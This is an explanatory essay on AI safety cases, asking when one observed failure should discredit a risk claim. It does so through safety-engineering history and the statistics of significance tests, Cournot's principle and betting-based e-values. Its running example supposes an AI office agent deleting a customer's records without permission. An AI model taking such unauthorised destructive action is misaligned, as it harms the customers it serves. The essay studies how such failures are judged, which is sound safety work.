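# When a single observed failure should overturn a safety case for an AI system

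## What a safety case claims and how a failure can contradict it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear reactors, oil platforms and aircraft have written safety cases for decades, and developers of the most capable AI systems have recently adopted the idea. The argument often rests on a claim that some harm is very improbable. If that harm then happens, it could be bad luck, since very improbable events do sometimes occur. It could also mean that the claim was false and that more failures will follow.

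### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety case as having claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system, for instance that a model cannot carry out a particular harmful task. Evidence is whatever establishes the relevant facts, such as test results or operating data. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Suppose testers spend a month trying to make a model do the harmful task and fail. Their failed attempts are evidence, and the argument has to give reasons to expect that millions of users would fail too.

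*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adds the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument is supposed to hold. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe enough. The safety consultancy Adelard also asks authors to state the assumptions and judgements behind the argument. This is useful after a failure, which may contradict one of those assumptions rather than the claim itself.

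Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere, assurance had mostly meant following fixed design rules. A series of accidents from the 1960s to the 1980s led critics to doubt that following rules made companies think hard about the dangers of their own plant. One of those accidents, in July 1988, destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. The public inquiry's recommendations led to regulations in 1992 that required a safety case for every offshore installation in British waters. From the end of November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation there unless the regulator had accepted its safety case, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995).

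In 2024, several research papers proposed extending safety cases to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), and the UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for desired behaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases as "an aspirational north star", so they are a goal it has not yet reached.

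Some safety engineers think that AI safety cases leave out something that traditional ones include. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model by the absence of bad behaviour in tests, whereas an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions that engineers made throughout its development. If the main evidence for a model's safety is that nobody has seen it misbehave, the first serious misbehaviour removes most of that evidence. More evidence would remain if the case also had independent support from the model's design.

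### Three forms of risk claim

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, killing all 14 people aboard. Its safety case, completed not long before, had found that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, reported in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks in that case, including the fatal one, had never been properly closed off. He concluded that because no system is absolutely safe, a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe.

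That leaves open how a developer should word the risk claim, the part of the case that puts a limit on a named harm. The AI Security Institute's researchers still count the wording of the top-level claim among their unsolved problems (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, give a list of these). Three forms are common enough to need separate names:

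- **The impossibility claim:** this system cannot cause the harm.
- **The whole-deployment claim:** the chance that this system causes the harm at any time during its deployment is below 1 in 1,000.
- **The rate claim:** this system causes the harm at a rate below 1 in 100 million sessions.

A single failure refutes the impossibility claim, because the claim implies that the harm never happens. This assumes that the event really was the harm the claim describes and that it fell within the claim's scope. In the example safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the scope allows for some later improvement in the model, such as from a year of better prompting, and the developer must write a new case once the model exceeds that allowance. A failure after that point would be alarming, but it would not contradict the old claim.

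If the harm occurs, that does not logically contradict the whole-deployment claim, because an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance can still happen. More data will not settle the matter either, because there is only one deployment and the claim is compatible with the harm occurring or not occurring during it.

Evidence can accumulate against the rate claim, but no number of failures strictly contradicts it. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 100 million and ten failures occur in the first 100,000 sessions. If sessions fail independently, the probability of this is roughly 3 in 10^37. It would be unreasonable to keep believing the claim, but the observations don't contradict it, because their probability is not zero. Rejecting the claim therefore requires a further rule about how improbable the observations must be, or about what else could explain them. People who disagree about whether one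 failure should overturn a safety case mostly disagree about that rule.

Real safety cases mix these forms. The example from Buhl and colleagues states its objective as a rate: the system must have a probability below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. It supports this objective with what they call an inability argument, a set of statements that the model lacks particular dangerous capabilities. A single demonstration could refute one of those statements outright. The objective would then be unsupported but not necessarily false, since a model that has a dangerous capability may still never kill anyone with it.

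### Exposure and the running example

Suppose an AI agent carries out office tasks for customers, and each task is one session. Before release, the developer lists the events that count as serious failures, such as deleting a customer's records without permission. The developer also makes the risk claim that the agent will have at most one serious failure per 100 million sessions on average. The agent later has its first serious failure.

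How surprising this is depends on the exposure, which is the amount of use over which a failure could have occurred. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the exposure. If each session fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small *p* this is very nearly e^(−*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability of at least one failure, shown in the last column below.

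| Sessions so far | Expected failures at the claimed limit | Probability that the first failure has come by now |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 5 million | 0.05 | 4.9% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |

All these figures are upper bounds, because the developer claims a failure rate of *at most* 1 in 100 million. If the true rate is lower, an early failure is even less likely.

In all three rows, the same failure occurs, with one agent deleting one set of a customer's records. If the claim is true, a failure within 100,000 sessions had at most a 1 in 1,000 chance, and a failure within 5 million had about a 1 in 20 chance. Within 100 million sessions, a failure was more likely than not, and the developer could point out that the claim had led everyone to expect one. Most people will feel differently about the top and bottom rows. The middle row is harder to judge, and the available rules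 don't all give the same result for it.

The number of sessions links the rate claim to the whole-deployment claim. For a deployment of 100,000 sessions the two are nearly equivalent, since a rate of 1 in 100 million gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of any failure. For 100 million sessions, keeping the total chance below 1 in 1,000 requires a rate of about 1 in 100 *billion*. A developer who switches between the two claims without stating the number of sessions may therefore have strengthened or weakened the claim a thousandfold.

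### Some statistical vocabulary

A *probability model* is a set of assumptions that gives a probability to every possible observation. For the table, the assumptions are that sessions fail independently and at a constant rate. A *hypothesis* is a specific statement about whatever the model leaves open, for instance that the failure rate is 1 in 100 million. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the actual observation if the hypothesis were true. A *prior* is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the observation.

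How strongly a single failure counts as evidence depends on the hypotheses being compared. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a benchmark of 520 trials in which the model produces exactly one harmful output, and compares an unsafe hypothesis, with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, to a safer one with half that rate. The single harm is 1.54 times as probable under the unsafe hypothesis, which is rather weak evidence for it. If the rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the expected number of harms is about five under the unsafe hypothesis and between two and three under the safer one. A single harm is then fewer than expected under either, and it is nearly seven times as probable under the safer hypothesis.

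The probability model can also be wrong, and for AI systems the weak point is the assumption that sessions fail independently. Millions of sessions may run on the same software, so a bad update or a newly published way around the safeguards could cause thousands of them to fail in one afternoon. A long period of trouble-free use beforehand would then be much less reassuring than the number of sessions suggests.

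### Discredit, overturn, stop

Whether one failure is enough depends on which response is being considered. *Discrediting* the risk claim means no longer believing it. *Overturning* the safety case means withdrawing the argument that rests on that claim. *Stopping* means halting the system. These often happen together, but each can happen without the others.

Suppose investigators find that the office agent deleted the records by a route that the safety case had ruled out. Someone could still reasonably believe that the true failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, but the published argument for that rate no longer holds, and the developer should withdraw the case. Or suppose the developer no longer believes the rate is below 1 in 100 million but thinks the remaining evidence supports 1 in 10 million, and the regulator never required a lower rate. The original claim is discredited, but a revised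 case could replace the old one while the agent stays online.

British nuclear regulation supplies examples, though they concern warning signs rather than accidents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reported in 2021 that the reactors at Heysham 2 and Torness needed a safety case for continued operation because inspections of the graphite in one family of reactors had found a single crack of a particular kind. By 2024 they were running under a case that the regulator had assessed and permitted. It justified operation with a growing number of such cracks, up to a fixed limit on the core's total energy output. Reactor 3 at Hunterston B, by contrast, shut down for inspection in March 2018 and stayed shut while the operator developed a new case. According to the regulator's assessment, that case proposed about six more months of running.

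A developer can also stop before anyone has decided whether the safety case's claim still holds. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (August 2026) described a new procedure under which staff must pause a training run if automated monitoring raises an alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is not long enough to judge a safety case, and the procedure does not require anyone to. The procedure makes sense if a pause does little harm compared with the harm it might prevent, and even someone who thinks the alert is probably false can support it. Offshore law ties the two decisions together more closely, because an oil platform in British waters may not operate without an accepted safety case and so must stop if the case is overturned.

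### Four answers

The oldest of the four rules is the significance test, which rests on Cournot's principle that an event of very small probability, specified in advance, will not happen. *The universal measure of probabilistically nonrandom objects* (2026) traces the principle from Jacob Bernoulli to Andrei Kolmogorov. On this view, a failure that is improbable enough under the safety claim is evidence that the claim is false, even if no one has proposed an alternative.

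Other statisticians prefer to test a claim by betting against it. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains the central quantity, the e-value, as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the claim is true. The more the bettor wins from a failure, the stronger the evidence against the claim, and the size of the winnings depends on how the bettor placed the bets before the failure.

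A Bayesian starts with a prior probability for each of several hypotheses and updates it according to how likely the failure would be if that hypothesis were true. One hypothesis is that the safety argument contained a mistake, in which case its very low estimate of the risk of failure never deserved much confidence. Many engineers would first set that estimate aside and look for the fault, the defect that produces failures when the triggering conditions arise. They take the failure as evidence that a fault exists, and what should happen to the safety case depends on what they find.

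## The view that a specified improbable event refutes the claim

On this view, the developer specifies before deployment an event that would be very improbable if the risk claim were true, and gives up the claim if that event happens. This is the simplest of the four answers. Nobody has to decide how likely the claim was beforehand, or what else might explain the failure. A published risk claim already includes a harm and a number for how improbable it is, so a developer who has published one has done most of what this view requires.

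The people who hold this view don't regard it as a handy rule of thumb. They think it follows from what a probability is.

### From Bernoulli to Kolmogorov

Jacob Bernoulli proved, in a book published in 1713, that over a long enough series of independent trials the frequency of an event will very probably be close to its probability. To make definite predictions about real dice, he treated a very high probability as moral certainty. An event of very small probability is then morally impossible, and a sensible person expects not to see it. Others tried to work out how small the probability had to be. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon settled on one chance in 10,000.

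Bernoulli had offered a way of using probabilities. In 1843 the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot went further and made a claim about where they get their content. He argued that a heavy cone could in theory balance on its tip, but that this is physically impossible because its probability is vanishingly small. He added that "only this remark gives substance" to the mathematical theory of probability. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, think he was the first to make this claim about substance explicitly.

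The argument for Cournot's claim is roughly as follows. Suppose someone believes that a coin lands heads with probability 1/2. No single toss bears on that belief. A run of 10,000 tosses with 9,000 heads seems to bear on it heavily, but the mathematics shows only that such a run is extremely improbable for a fair coin. That is another probability, and calculating more of them can't connect the theory to what actually happens. Someone has to predict that the improbable event will not happen, and accept that the probabilities were wrong if it does. Paul Lévy made this point most clearly in 1925, and Émile Borel came to call the principle "the only law of chance". Maurice Fréchet named it after Cournot in 1949.

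Borel also refined Buffon's threshold. He considered a probability negligible at 1 in a million on the human scale, 1 in 10^15 on the scale of the Earth, and 1 in 10^50 on the scale of the cosmos.

Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 book gave probability theory the axioms it still uses. Only two pages of the book cover how the axioms relate to experience, and they contain two principles. Under Principle A, if one repeats the same conditions many times, one can be practically certain that the frequency of an event will differ only slightly from its probability. Under Principle B, which is Cournot's principle, one can be practically certain that an event with a very small probability will not occur when the conditions are realized just once.

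Whether a single failure can refute a safety case depends on which form of the principle one accepts. The weak form says only that events of very small probability happen very rarely in repeated trials, so someone who accepts only this form can dismiss one failure as one of the rare occasions. Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov held the strong form, which says that an event of very small probability won't happen. For them a test needs no further justification, because if the event does happen, that counts against the probability. Shafer and Vovk add that the weak form isn't enough even for ordinary statistics, because it supports only the conclusion that frequencies *usually* match probabilities. To estimate a probability from one actual series of trials, a statistician has to assume that they match in that series, which requires the strong form.

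The principle always had opponents. John Venn, who identified probability with frequency, called it a common mistake to assume that a very unlikely thing will not happen at all. In Germany, Emanuel Czuber rejected moral certainty because an event can happen however small its probability. Bruno de Finetti, who saw probabilities as degrees of belief, agreed that people should act as if very improbable events won't happen but thought this a tautology. By the 1960s the principle had nearly vanished. *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency* (Shafer, 2006) attributes much of this to the Second World War and the upheavals before it, which broke up the continental traditions that had sustained the principle. Shafer is the principle's leading living defender, so this explanation may be too favorable to it.

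### The exact statement

Shafer (2023), in *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, gives a version with a number attached. Let *P* be the probability distribution under test. Choose an event *E* in advance, and let α be its probability under *P*. Then

- if *E* happens, the score against *P* is 1/α;
- if *E* does not happen, the score is 0.

The score is the amount a bettor would hold after staking one unit on *E* at fair odds. The larger the score, the more it discredits *P*.

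The whole-deployment claim fits this statement almost perfectly. Suppose the developer of the office agent claims that the chance of *E*, the event that any serious failure occurs during the deployment, is below 1 in 1,000. If *E* occurs, the score against the claim is more than 1,000. The developer chose both *E* and the list of events that count as serious failures, so nobody can complain that a critic chose *E* to make the developer look bad.

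Shafer's statement contains no cutoff. A score of 1,000 discredits *P* more than a score of 20 does, but the reader must decide what score is enough. The score also tests *P* as a whole. If the developer calculated the 1 in 1,000 from a failure rate and assumptions about how customers would use the agent, the failure is evidence that the rate or at least one assumption is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

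### Fisher, Popper and Gillies

Ronald Fisher reached a similar view from a British tradition that, as Shafer points out, treated testing as a separate problem from the meaning of probability. Fisher's significance test uses a quantity calculated from the data, called a test statistic, and orders its possible values from ordinary to extreme. The p-value is the probability, if the hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Fisher argued that when the p-value is very small, either something exceptionally rare has occurred or the hypothesis is false.

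It is hard to dispute that either the hypothesis is false or an exceptionally rare event has occurred, but that does not establish which one to believe. A p-value of 0.001 does not mean that the hypothesis has a 0.1% chance of being true. To reject the hypothesis on this basis, one must also be unwilling to believe in exceptionally rare events, which is Cournot's principle or something very close to it.

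Karl Popper wanted such a rule because he held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by observation, and no observation strictly contradicts a probability claim. His solution, quoted in *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022), was "a methodological decision to regard highly improbable events as ruled out". He then asked how improbable an event must be to count as ruled out, but was reluctant to pick a number.

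In *A Falsifying Rule for Probability Statements*, Gillies (1971) tries to state when an observation falsifies a probability hypothesis. Like Fisher, Gillies picks a standard event that is highly improbable if the hypothesis is true and treats the hypothesis as falsified if that event occurs. In a book on the subject, Gillies connects probability theory with experience through falsifiability rather than through a definition of probability. A rule of this kind will sometimes reject a true hypothesis. With a 5% cutoff, it does so up to 5% of the time, and everyone who adopts the rule knows this in advance.

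The cutoff has to be chosen rather than discovered, but in a safety case this is more of an advantage than a weakness. Regulators and developers routinely make binding conventions, and they could agree that a failure within the first million sessions will end the claim even if they agree on nothing in the philosophy of probability.

*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* suggests first asking which hypotheses are *falsifiable*, whatever cutoff is eventually chosen. Roughly, a hypothesis is falsifiable if, for any tolerated chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a test that stays within that chance and, if the hypothesis is false, becomes almost certain to reject it as data accumulate. The claim that the office agent fails at most once per 100 million sessions qualifies, given enough sessions. The whole-deployment claim does not, because there will be only one deployment and the sample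 cannot grow. That claim can be refuted only under a convention that counts a single improbable event as a refutation.

### When the office agent fails

For the rate claim, somebody has to choose what to measure. The natural test statistic is the number of sessions up to the first failure, with small numbers counting as extreme. If the developer fixes this before release, the p-value of a first failure is the probability that it would have come at least as early as it did:

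p-value = 1 − e^(−*x*),

where *x* is the expected number of failures by that point at the claimed limit. The results match the probabilities in the earlier table: 0.001 at 100,000 sessions, 0.049 at 5 million, which just passes the conventional 5% cutoff, and 0.63 at 100 million, where the failure is no real evidence against the claim.

When *x* is small, the p-value is nearly equal to *x*, the fraction of the claimed average interval between failures that had passed when the failure occurred. A single failure is strong evidence against the claim only if that fraction is small. Solving the formula for exposure gives the latest point at which a first failure would meet each cutoff.

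| Cutoff | The first failure must come within |
|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1 million sessions |
| 1% | 1 million sessions |
| 0.1% | 100,000 sessions |
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 10,000 sessions |
| 1 in a million (Borel's human scale) | 100 sessions |

Even if the first session fails, the p-value is 1 in 100 million, so no single failure could refute this claim at Borel's stricter thresholds, such as 1 in 10^15.

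The lower the claimed failure rate, the longer the period in which a first failure can refute the claim. If the developer had claimed at most one failure per 10 billion sessions, a first failure at any time in the first 513 million would have crossed the 5% cutoff. For a claim of one in 10 million, that period would have ended after about 513,000 sessions.

A large p-value does not show that the claim is true, however. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is one per 50 million sessions, twice the claimed limit. The agent would still have a 13.5% chance of completing its first 100 million sessions without a failure. A first failure at that point is compatible with the claim and also with rates that the claim excludes.

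The formula assumes that sessions fail independently, which is doubtful when one bad update can affect thousands of them. This matters little for early failures, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, however they depend on each other. If each session has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of failing, then the chance of a failure somewhere in the first 100,000 is at most 1 in 1,000, even if failures cluster. The developer could defend the claim only by saying that it was about a long-run average and that the early sessions were always going to be the dangerous ones, which would weaken most safety cases.

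Shafer's score depends on the event named beforehand, so it isn't always the reciprocal of the p-value. Suppose the developer had named the event "a failure within the first 5 million sessions", which has probability 0.049. If the agent fails in session 100,000, the score is about 20. It would be 1,000 only if the developer had named a failure within the first 100,000 sessions. The p-value uses the actual time of the failure, so it gives a more finely graded report, but Shafer gives a p-value of 0.001 less force than the occurrence of a pre-specified event with that probability. If the developer names the first 100,000 sessions and the agent fails in session 100,001, however, the score is 0.

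### The lottery objection

Improbable events happen constantly. In an old French lottery, officials drew five numbers from 1 to 90. There are 43,949,268 possible sets of five, so every draw produced a result with a probability of about 1 in 44 million. If we accept the principle that the occurrence of an improbable event refutes a hypothesis, then every draw proved the lottery was rigged. Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms call this principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy", in a passage that Shafer (2024) quotes in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*. He thinks many mathematicians and philosophers, perhaps most, consider the lottery objection decisive.

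A critic could use the same reasoning to reject the safety claim for any AI system after a single failure. Suppose the office agent first fails in session 61,204,377. If the claim is true, the probability that this particular session would fail was at most 1 in 100 million. Every failure can be described that way, no matter how much trouble-free use came before it.

The reply is that nobody picked out session 61,204,377 until it failed. Vovk (2026), in *The non-mathematical section of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, finds the requirement that the event be chosen in advance implicit in both of Kolmogorov's principles, and finds a version of it in a remark Kolmogorov attached to them: if one is practically certain of each of a very large number of assertions, it does not follow that one can be practically certain of all of them together. So a customer can be practically certain that any given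 session will not fail, but nobody can be practically certain that 100 million sessions will all go well. At the claimed limit, the chance that they all will is only 37%. A critic could have named beforehand a failure *somewhere* in the first 61 million sessions, but that had a probability of about 46%.

Some improbable events seem telling even though nobody announced them in advance. *Resampling*, a textbook, describes a dealer who promises a royal flush and then deals one. Most people conclude that somebody fixed the cards. They don't suspect this when the dealer deals a nondescript hand that is just as rare, unless the dealer had announced exactly that hand. But a royal flush is surprising even if the dealer said nothing beforehand, because the hand already has a meaning. Shafer therefore allows "simple to describe" to replace "specified in advance" in some cases. Few events have short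 descriptions. For most of the lottery's millions of possible results, the shortest description is the list of numbers.

Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, adds a third way for an event to qualify: some plausible alternative makes it highly probable. Quite a few events may then qualify, so Shafer proposes setting the threshold low enough that the chance of at least one of them happening stays small. With 20 such events at 1 in 1,000 each, that chance could be as high as 1 in 50.

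The reply works, but it makes the bare principle, which was about probabilities alone, depend on what somebody wrote down and when. Two companies could have the same failure after the same exposure, and only the one that had named it beforehand would clearly have to give up its claim. In an article of July 2026, Shafer concedes that "something is wrong" with the bare principle. He now endorses a narrower prediction, that a forecaster who has withstood certain tests will withstand similar ones. A new kind of AI system may have no such record, in which case its developer had little warrant for predicting zero failures.

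### One session or a hundred thousand

Kolmogorov's Principle B covers a single realization of the conditions. If the realization is one session, the principle lets us predict that this session will not fail. That prediction doesn't help us tell claims apart, because we would make the same one for an agent that fails once per million sessions. The p-values above all come from treating a long run of sessions as one large trial and applying the principle to that trial.

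Kolmogorov's axioms don't guarantee that Principle B can be applied to combined trials. The older, classical definition of probability, the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally likely cases, implied that the probabilities of separate trials multiply. Kolmogorov's system separates a probability distribution from a real experiment, and the multiplication rule is an extra assumption about the experiment. Kolmogorov used Principle A to connect probability with frequency directly. Vovk thinks it natural to apply Principle B to combined trials as well, and doubts that probability theory would be of much use otherwise.

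Galvan (2024), in *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability*, builds repetition into the principle. By his test, an event chosen in advance is practically certain if and only if its frequency in a long sequence of trials is very close to 1. Such an event will almost certainly occur in a single trial. Let *P*^*n* be the distribution for *n* trials obtained by multiplying the probabilities. In Galvan's version, *P* governs an experiment if there is some number δ below 1 such that, for every *n*, any event with probability at least δ under *P*^*n* is practically certain when one runs the experiment *n* times.

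The phrase "for every *n*" lets us distinguish rival claims. Failure rates of 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million both make success practically certain in a single session. Over 10 billion sessions, the lower rate makes between 50 and 150 failures practically certain, while the higher rate makes between 850 and 1,150 practically certain. These outcomes can't both happen, so they can't both be practically certain, and at most one of the two rates governs the agent. Galvan uses the same reasoning to prove in general that at most one probability distribution can govern an experiment.

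He admits that "for every *n*" is an idealization, because it requires strict independence over any number of trials. The idealization is even less realistic for AI systems, because ten billion sessions would probably span many updates, and an updated agent is arguably a different experiment. An early failure mostly avoids this problem, since only the first 100,000 sessions or so have to count as one trial.

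### The objection that a test needs a rival

The philosophers Ian Hacking and Elliott Sober and the statistician Richard Royall raise a more serious objection. They argue that an observation's low probability under a hypothesis is evidence against that hypothesis only if some rival makes the observation more probable. Jerzy Neyman reached a similar position during a long quarrel with Fisher. Neyman (1956) maintained that a purely probabilistic theory of tests requires alternative hypotheses and the probabilities of both kinds of error, rejecting a true hypothesis and keeping a false one.

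Even an improbable event specified in advance need not refute the claim, as the office agent example shows. Suppose a critic announces before release that the claim will be refuted if the first failure falls between session 100 million and session 114 million. At the claimed limit, this has a probability of 4.8%, almost the same as a failure within the first 5 million sessions. The first failure then occurs in session 107 million, and by Shafer's formula the score against the claim is about 21. Yet an agent ten times as dangerous as the claim allows would have only about a 1 in 29,000 chance of first failing in that window, because it would almost certainly have failed long before. A first failure in the window is about 1,400 times as probable at the claimed limit as at the dangerous rate. No constant failure rate makes it noticeably more probable than the claimed one does, so it should not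 count against the claim.

*On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* discusses a related point made by Neyman and later by Michael Redhead. Two falsifying rules can conflict because so many different events are improbable. For example, a first failure in session 50,000 refutes the claim under the early-failure test but not under the critic's window, while a first failure in session 107 million refutes it only under the critic's window.

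A follower of Fisher would answer that nobody sensible would choose the critic's window, and that early failures count as extreme because they are what a dangerous agent would produce. This answer relies on some idea of an alternative, if only "more dangerous than claimed", and the Fisherian has to concede that. But the alternative doesn't have to be a detailed hypothesis that assigns its own probabilities, which is a considerable advantage for AI systems. When a system fails in a way that nobody imagined, engineers may need weeks to develop such a hypothesis, and requiring one would protect the risk claim until they did. Gillies similarly objects that the method of Neyman and Egon Pearson artificially restricts the alternatives.

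For the office agent, the two camps choose the same event. Neyman and Pearson look for the event that is most probable if the hypothesis is false, among those that are equally improbable if it is true. Which event that is usually depends on the alternative, but here an early first failure is the most probable of these events under any higher constant failure rate.

Shafer shows that anyone who bets against *P* implicitly chooses a rival distribution *Q*. The probability of each outcome under *Q* is its probability under *P* multiplied by what the bet pays on that outcome. Staking everything on a failure within 100,000 sessions therefore implies a *Q* under which such a failure is certain. The score of 1,000 is the failure's probability under *Q*, which is 1, divided by its probability under *P*, which is 0.001. No other rival can give a higher ratio, since no probability is above 1. So Shafer's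 score is the upper limit on how strongly the event *E* can favour any rival over *P*.

For a failure within the first 100 million sessions, the likelihood ratio against the claim is at most 1.6, so even someone who rejects Cournot's principle entirely should agree that learning of such a failure is very weak evidence. For a failure within the first 100,000, the maximum is 1,000, though a realistic rival hypothesis may give a much lower ratio. If the rival is one failure per million sessions, the ratio is 95. Whether that is enough to abandon the claim depends on how plausible the rival was before the failure, which a significance test does not take into account.

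## The view that the claim should be tested by betting against it

On this view, a developer who says that an AI agent has at most one serious failure per 100 million sessions should be willing to accept bets at those odds. A critic tests the claim by betting imaginary money on failures. If the money multiplies, that is strong evidence against the claim. As with the significance test, nobody has to decide beforehand how probable the claim is. But the critic can keep betting after the first failure, and the result is an amount of money rather than a yes or no.

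### The game

Shafer and Vovk have rebuilt much of probability theory on a game with three players, an approach they call game-theoretic probability. Each round goes as follows:

1. Forecaster offers odds on what will happen next.
2. Skeptic looks at the offer and decides how much to bet, if anything.
3. Reality, which stands for whatever settles the matter, produces the outcome.
4. Skeptic wins or loses the bet and takes the remaining capital into the next round.

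For the office agent, each session is a round. The developer plays Forecaster and offers a ticket that pays one unit if the session ends in a serious failure. The ticket costs one hundred-millionth of a unit, which would be its average payout if the agent failed at exactly the claimed limit. A regulator, an outside auditor or the developer's own safety team can play Skeptic.

The developer claimed that failures would happen *at most* once in 100 million, not that they would happen that often, so Skeptic may buy tickets at that price but may not sell them. Shafer allows one-sided offers like this and does not limit what the players may know, so Skeptic can read the incident log, talk to the engineers and bet more heavily on the day after an update.

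The bets don't have to involve real money. Shafer (2020), in *Testing by betting*, imagines staking an amount so small that he doesn't care whether he loses it. But he insists that Skeptic declare each bet before the outcome is known. This answers the lottery objection, since nobody can bet on session 61,204,377 after it has failed.

### What counts as winning

Shafer's principle is that Skeptic discredits Forecaster by starting with one unit, never risking more than that unit, and finishing with a large multiple of it. Forecaster is discredited more as the multiple grows. Shafer doesn't derive this principle from anything deeper. It has the same role in betting tests that Cournot's principle has in significance tests, and it includes Cournot's principle as the special case in which Skeptic stakes everything on one improbable event.

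The rule against risking more than the first unit is essential. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) points out that gamblers who raise their bets to make up for losses often come out ahead for a while. A Skeptic with unlimited credit could do the same against an honest developer. A Skeptic must also report every bet, because someone who makes 50 separate bets and mentions only the best one will look more skilled than they are. Only the final capital counts, so a Skeptic who was once 200 units ahead and then lost everything scores zero.

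In 2020, Shafer suggested that if Skeptic multiplied the stake by 5, the result might merit attention, and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. When he asks in his July 2026 article how much Skeptic must win, he answers, "It depends." How far a win discredits the claim now depends partly on the players' reputations. Cautious betting over many rounds by someone with expertise is more persuasive than a careless bet based on magical thinking.

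A score of 50 from auditors who had bet modestly against the agent for months would count for more than a score of 50 from a stranger with a hunch. This is sensible, because many strangers have hunches and some will win by luck. Readers therefore can't decide from the score alone how far to distrust the developer. They also need a judgement from outside the game about the players, though not a probability for the claim.

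### E-values and test martingales

An e-value is the factor by which a bet against a claim multiplied its stake, where the bet is fair or unfavourable to the bettor if the claim is true. In mathematical terms, it is a quantity *E* that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 under every probability distribution *P* that the claim allows. Large e-values are therefore rare if the claim is true. Markov's inequality makes this exact, and its proof takes two lines:

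- The outcomes with *E* ≥ 1/α contribute at least (1/α) × *P*(*E* ≥ 1/α) to the expected value of *E*, and the other outcomes contribute at least zero.
- The expected value is at most 1, so *P*(*E* ≥ 1/α) ≤ α.

If the claim is true, then, a bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of multiplying its stake by 20 or more.

A test martingale is the running capital of a bettor who starts with one unit, bets repeatedly against the claim at the odds it implies, and never goes into debt. Jordan (2026) compares the situation to a casino. If the claim is true, no betting system can turn the odds in the bettor's favour, but if it is false, a bettor who places the bets wisely can make the capital grow exponentially.

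The French mathematician Jean Ville, who first formulated the idea in 1939, proved a much stronger version of Markov's inequality. If the claim is true, the probability that the capital *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the betting continues. To see why, suppose Skeptic plans to quit when the capital first reaches 1/α. This plan is itself a betting strategy, and no strategy makes a fair or unfavourable game profitable on average. The capital at the moment of quitting is therefore an e-value, and Markov's inequality applies to it.

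The idea behind e-values is much older than the name, which dates from 2019, according to *E-values* (Grünwald, Koolen and Ziegel). The textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) warns that statisticians often know little about e-values beyond the definition.

### Betting against a failure rate

Let *L*₀ be the claimed limit, 1 in 100 million per session. Suppose Skeptic suspects that the true rate is *r* times higher and bets accordingly. In each session Skeptic spends a fraction of the current capital on tickets, very nearly (*r* − 1)*L*₀. For *r* = 100 this is about a millionth of the capital. Skeptic chooses the exact fraction so that

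- a failure multiplies the capital by *r*;
- a session without a failure multiplies it by *g* = (1 − *rL*₀)/(1 − *L*₀), which is slightly less than 1.

If the agent fails at exactly the claimed limit, the expected multiplier for one session is

*L*₀ × *r* + (1 − *L*₀) × *g* = *rL*₀ + (1 − *rL*₀) = 1,

so the bet is fair. After *n* sessions with *k* failures, the capital is *r*^*k* × *g*^(*n* − *k*). Because *L*₀ is tiny, this is very nearly

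capital = *r*^*k* × e^(−(*r* − 1)*x*),

where *x* = *nL*₀ is the number of failures expected at the claimed limit. The first factor is what Skeptic has gained from failures, and the second is what the tickets have cost.

This is also the likelihood ratio between the suspected rate and the claimed one. Ramdas and colleagues explain that if the suspicion is correct, no other bet makes the expected logarithm of the capital grow faster. The idea goes back to John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, who asked in the 1950s how to bet on a biased coin at even odds. According to Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf in ERCIM News' *E-values* (2026), if the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the gambler should bet 40% of the current capital on heads every time. Betting everything would win more on average in a single toss, but a gambler who kept doing it would eventually lose all the capital.

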